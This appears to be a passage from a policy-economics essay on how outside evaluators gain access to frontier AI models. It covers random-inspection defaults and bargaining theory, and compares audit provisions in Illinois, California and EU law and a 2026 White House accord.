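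The parties have to bargain before they know the lottery's result, because once it is known, one side has full control and the original problem returns. Cramton and colleagues make the same criticism of a US government plan to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery and let the winners resell them. The applicants would have done better to share the licence and bargain before the draw. A third party could choose the releases for inspection and seal the result cryptographically, much as deVadoss proposes for audit samples, then reveal it after the bargaining ends.

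#### Choosing the chance of inspection

An even chance suits the uniform example because access is worthwhile in half of all cases. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, give a more general rule. When types are independent and values are private, everyone is willing to take part if the default is a lottery with the same probabilities as the contract's outcomes.

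Access is worthwhile seven times out of eight in the earlier case where it is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units and costs between 0 and 1. A seven-in-eight chance of inspection would therefore secure participation in that case but would be too high in the uniform example. A lawmaker would need to estimate how often reviews are worthwhile, which is difficult but easier than estimating each developer's costs.

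A fixed share of access, such as three guaranteed weeks out of six, could replace the lottery in some cases. Segal and Whinston prove that this works when payoffs are convex, which here means that each additional week is worth at least as much to the evaluator as the one before and burdens the developer no more. In practice, later weeks are probably worth less to the evaluator, so the lottery is the safer choice.

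Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* shows that many other defaults make efficient bargaining impossible. One condition for this result is that some types can stay out of the bargaining without changing the efficient outcome and are also the worst types for the other side to face. If the model is closed by default, the developer with the highest possible cost is such a type, because its model would stay closed anyway. If the evaluator is guaranteed the right to inspect, the developer with no cost is such a type.

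When an evaluator that works for the public has a random right of access, and access would cost the developer more than it is worth to the evaluator, the developer pays the evaluator to give up its chance of inspecting. This is efficient for the two of them, but the public loses a review it might have wanted.

### What the laws require

None of the laws and agreements below creates such a lottery. Most leave deep access to negotiation, though Illinois requires a yearly audit and the European Union can demand access when it wants to investigate.

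| Instrument | Who must grant what, and to whom | From when | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must give an auditor of their choice the materials it needs | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; the state designates qualified auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register to do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | None for developers |
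| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models must give the European Commission access for an evaluation | 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must involve outside evaluators for the riskiest models | On signing | No direct penalty for not signing |
| White House accord | Six companies agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal penalty |

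#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act's main safety duties. Those duties include following their own published plans for managing catastrophic risk, a subject OpenAI's November pilots left out. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require such audits.

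The auditor is entitled to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on site and keep them confidential, and may restrict note-taking. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The report must recommend improvements where the developer has materially departed from its duties, but the auditor cannot require them.

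Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it fails to have the audit done and up to $3 million for each later failure. The same penalties apply if it does not follow its own safety plan. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

Under the Act, a developer can refuse any particular auditor without penalty, but it can't refuse them all. METR, for example, gains no right of access to a developer that would rather hire someone else, and the developer can still look for a lenient auditor. Auditors may well still have no access by default for anything beyond the compliance audit, such as staff interviews or attacks on a monitoring system, depending on what counts as reasonably necessary material.

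Developers can also bargain over the default while the legislature is writing it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor begin a year later.

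#### California

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but give them no right of access. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but provides that no developer has to engage one (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

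The law may still change what developers gain from a review. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards will be relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could matter to companies such as OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026, according to ITPro. The agency must also consider an organisation's cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend it. This gives developers some information about evaluators' cybersecurity, which evaluators may know only imperfectly themselves.

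AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct covered audits after that date. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary study of a model's abilities may fall outside this definition. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

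Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of its own if the federal law includes audits that are at least as strict, so a later federal law could replace the Illinois default.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest right of access of these instruments. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are broadly large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic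 risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

For a developer, the Commission's power is a little like a random inspection, because the developer does not know whether the Commission will use it. But the Commission chooses its cases, and it would not sell its right to a developer that wanted to avoid a review.

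The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that do not sign it must show compliance in another way. Signatories agree to involve independent outside evaluators before releasing models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also give some outside researchers free access after release, and they may not normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, which is close to a standard cure period.

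#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in the voluntary accord of September 2026 to use internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The companies cannot be sued for breaking the accord. Like the September pledges, it may make refusing every evaluator more damaging to a company's reputation, but it does not change the legal default.

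### When a mandate forces too much access

A law that requires every review will sometimes force a developer to open its model for a review that costs more than it is worth. In the uniform example, half of all reviews would lose value this way, cancelling the gains from the other half. The quality of auditors is another concern. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a draft of AB 1405 was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported.

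The calculation omits the public's benefit, however. Suppose each review brings the same benefit to everyone else, and neither party takes it into account. The table compares four defaults by the average total gain per negotiation, using the best contract available without a subsidy:

| Default | No public benefit | $100,000 per review | $300,000 per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right of access | $56,000 | $84,000 | $141,000 |
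| Even chance of inspection, open to renegotiation | $67,000 | $117,000 | $217,000 |
| Certain right that the evaluator may sell back | $56,000 | $128,000 | $272,000 |
| Certain right that nobody may waive | 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Of these four, the random right is best if the public benefit is below about $48,000 per review. Between about $48,000 and $200,000, a guaranteed right that the evaluator may sell back is best. Above $200,000, a mandate that nobody can waive is best, but below $78,000 that mandate is worse than having no right of access.

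The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made trustworthy by building safeguards. The law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a review reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than one in 5,000, its public benefit would exceed $200,000. A thorough review of a dangerous system seems able to achieve that, but a superficial audit could easily fall short, and nobody has measured the effect of either.

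The penalty for refusal also affects how much unwanted access a mandate can force. A developer that would lose $5 million from an audit in Illinois could, in principle, refuse it and pay a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million. Few developers would refuse an evaluation at that price, so avoiding wasteful evaluations depends largely on how well the Commission chooses which models to examine.
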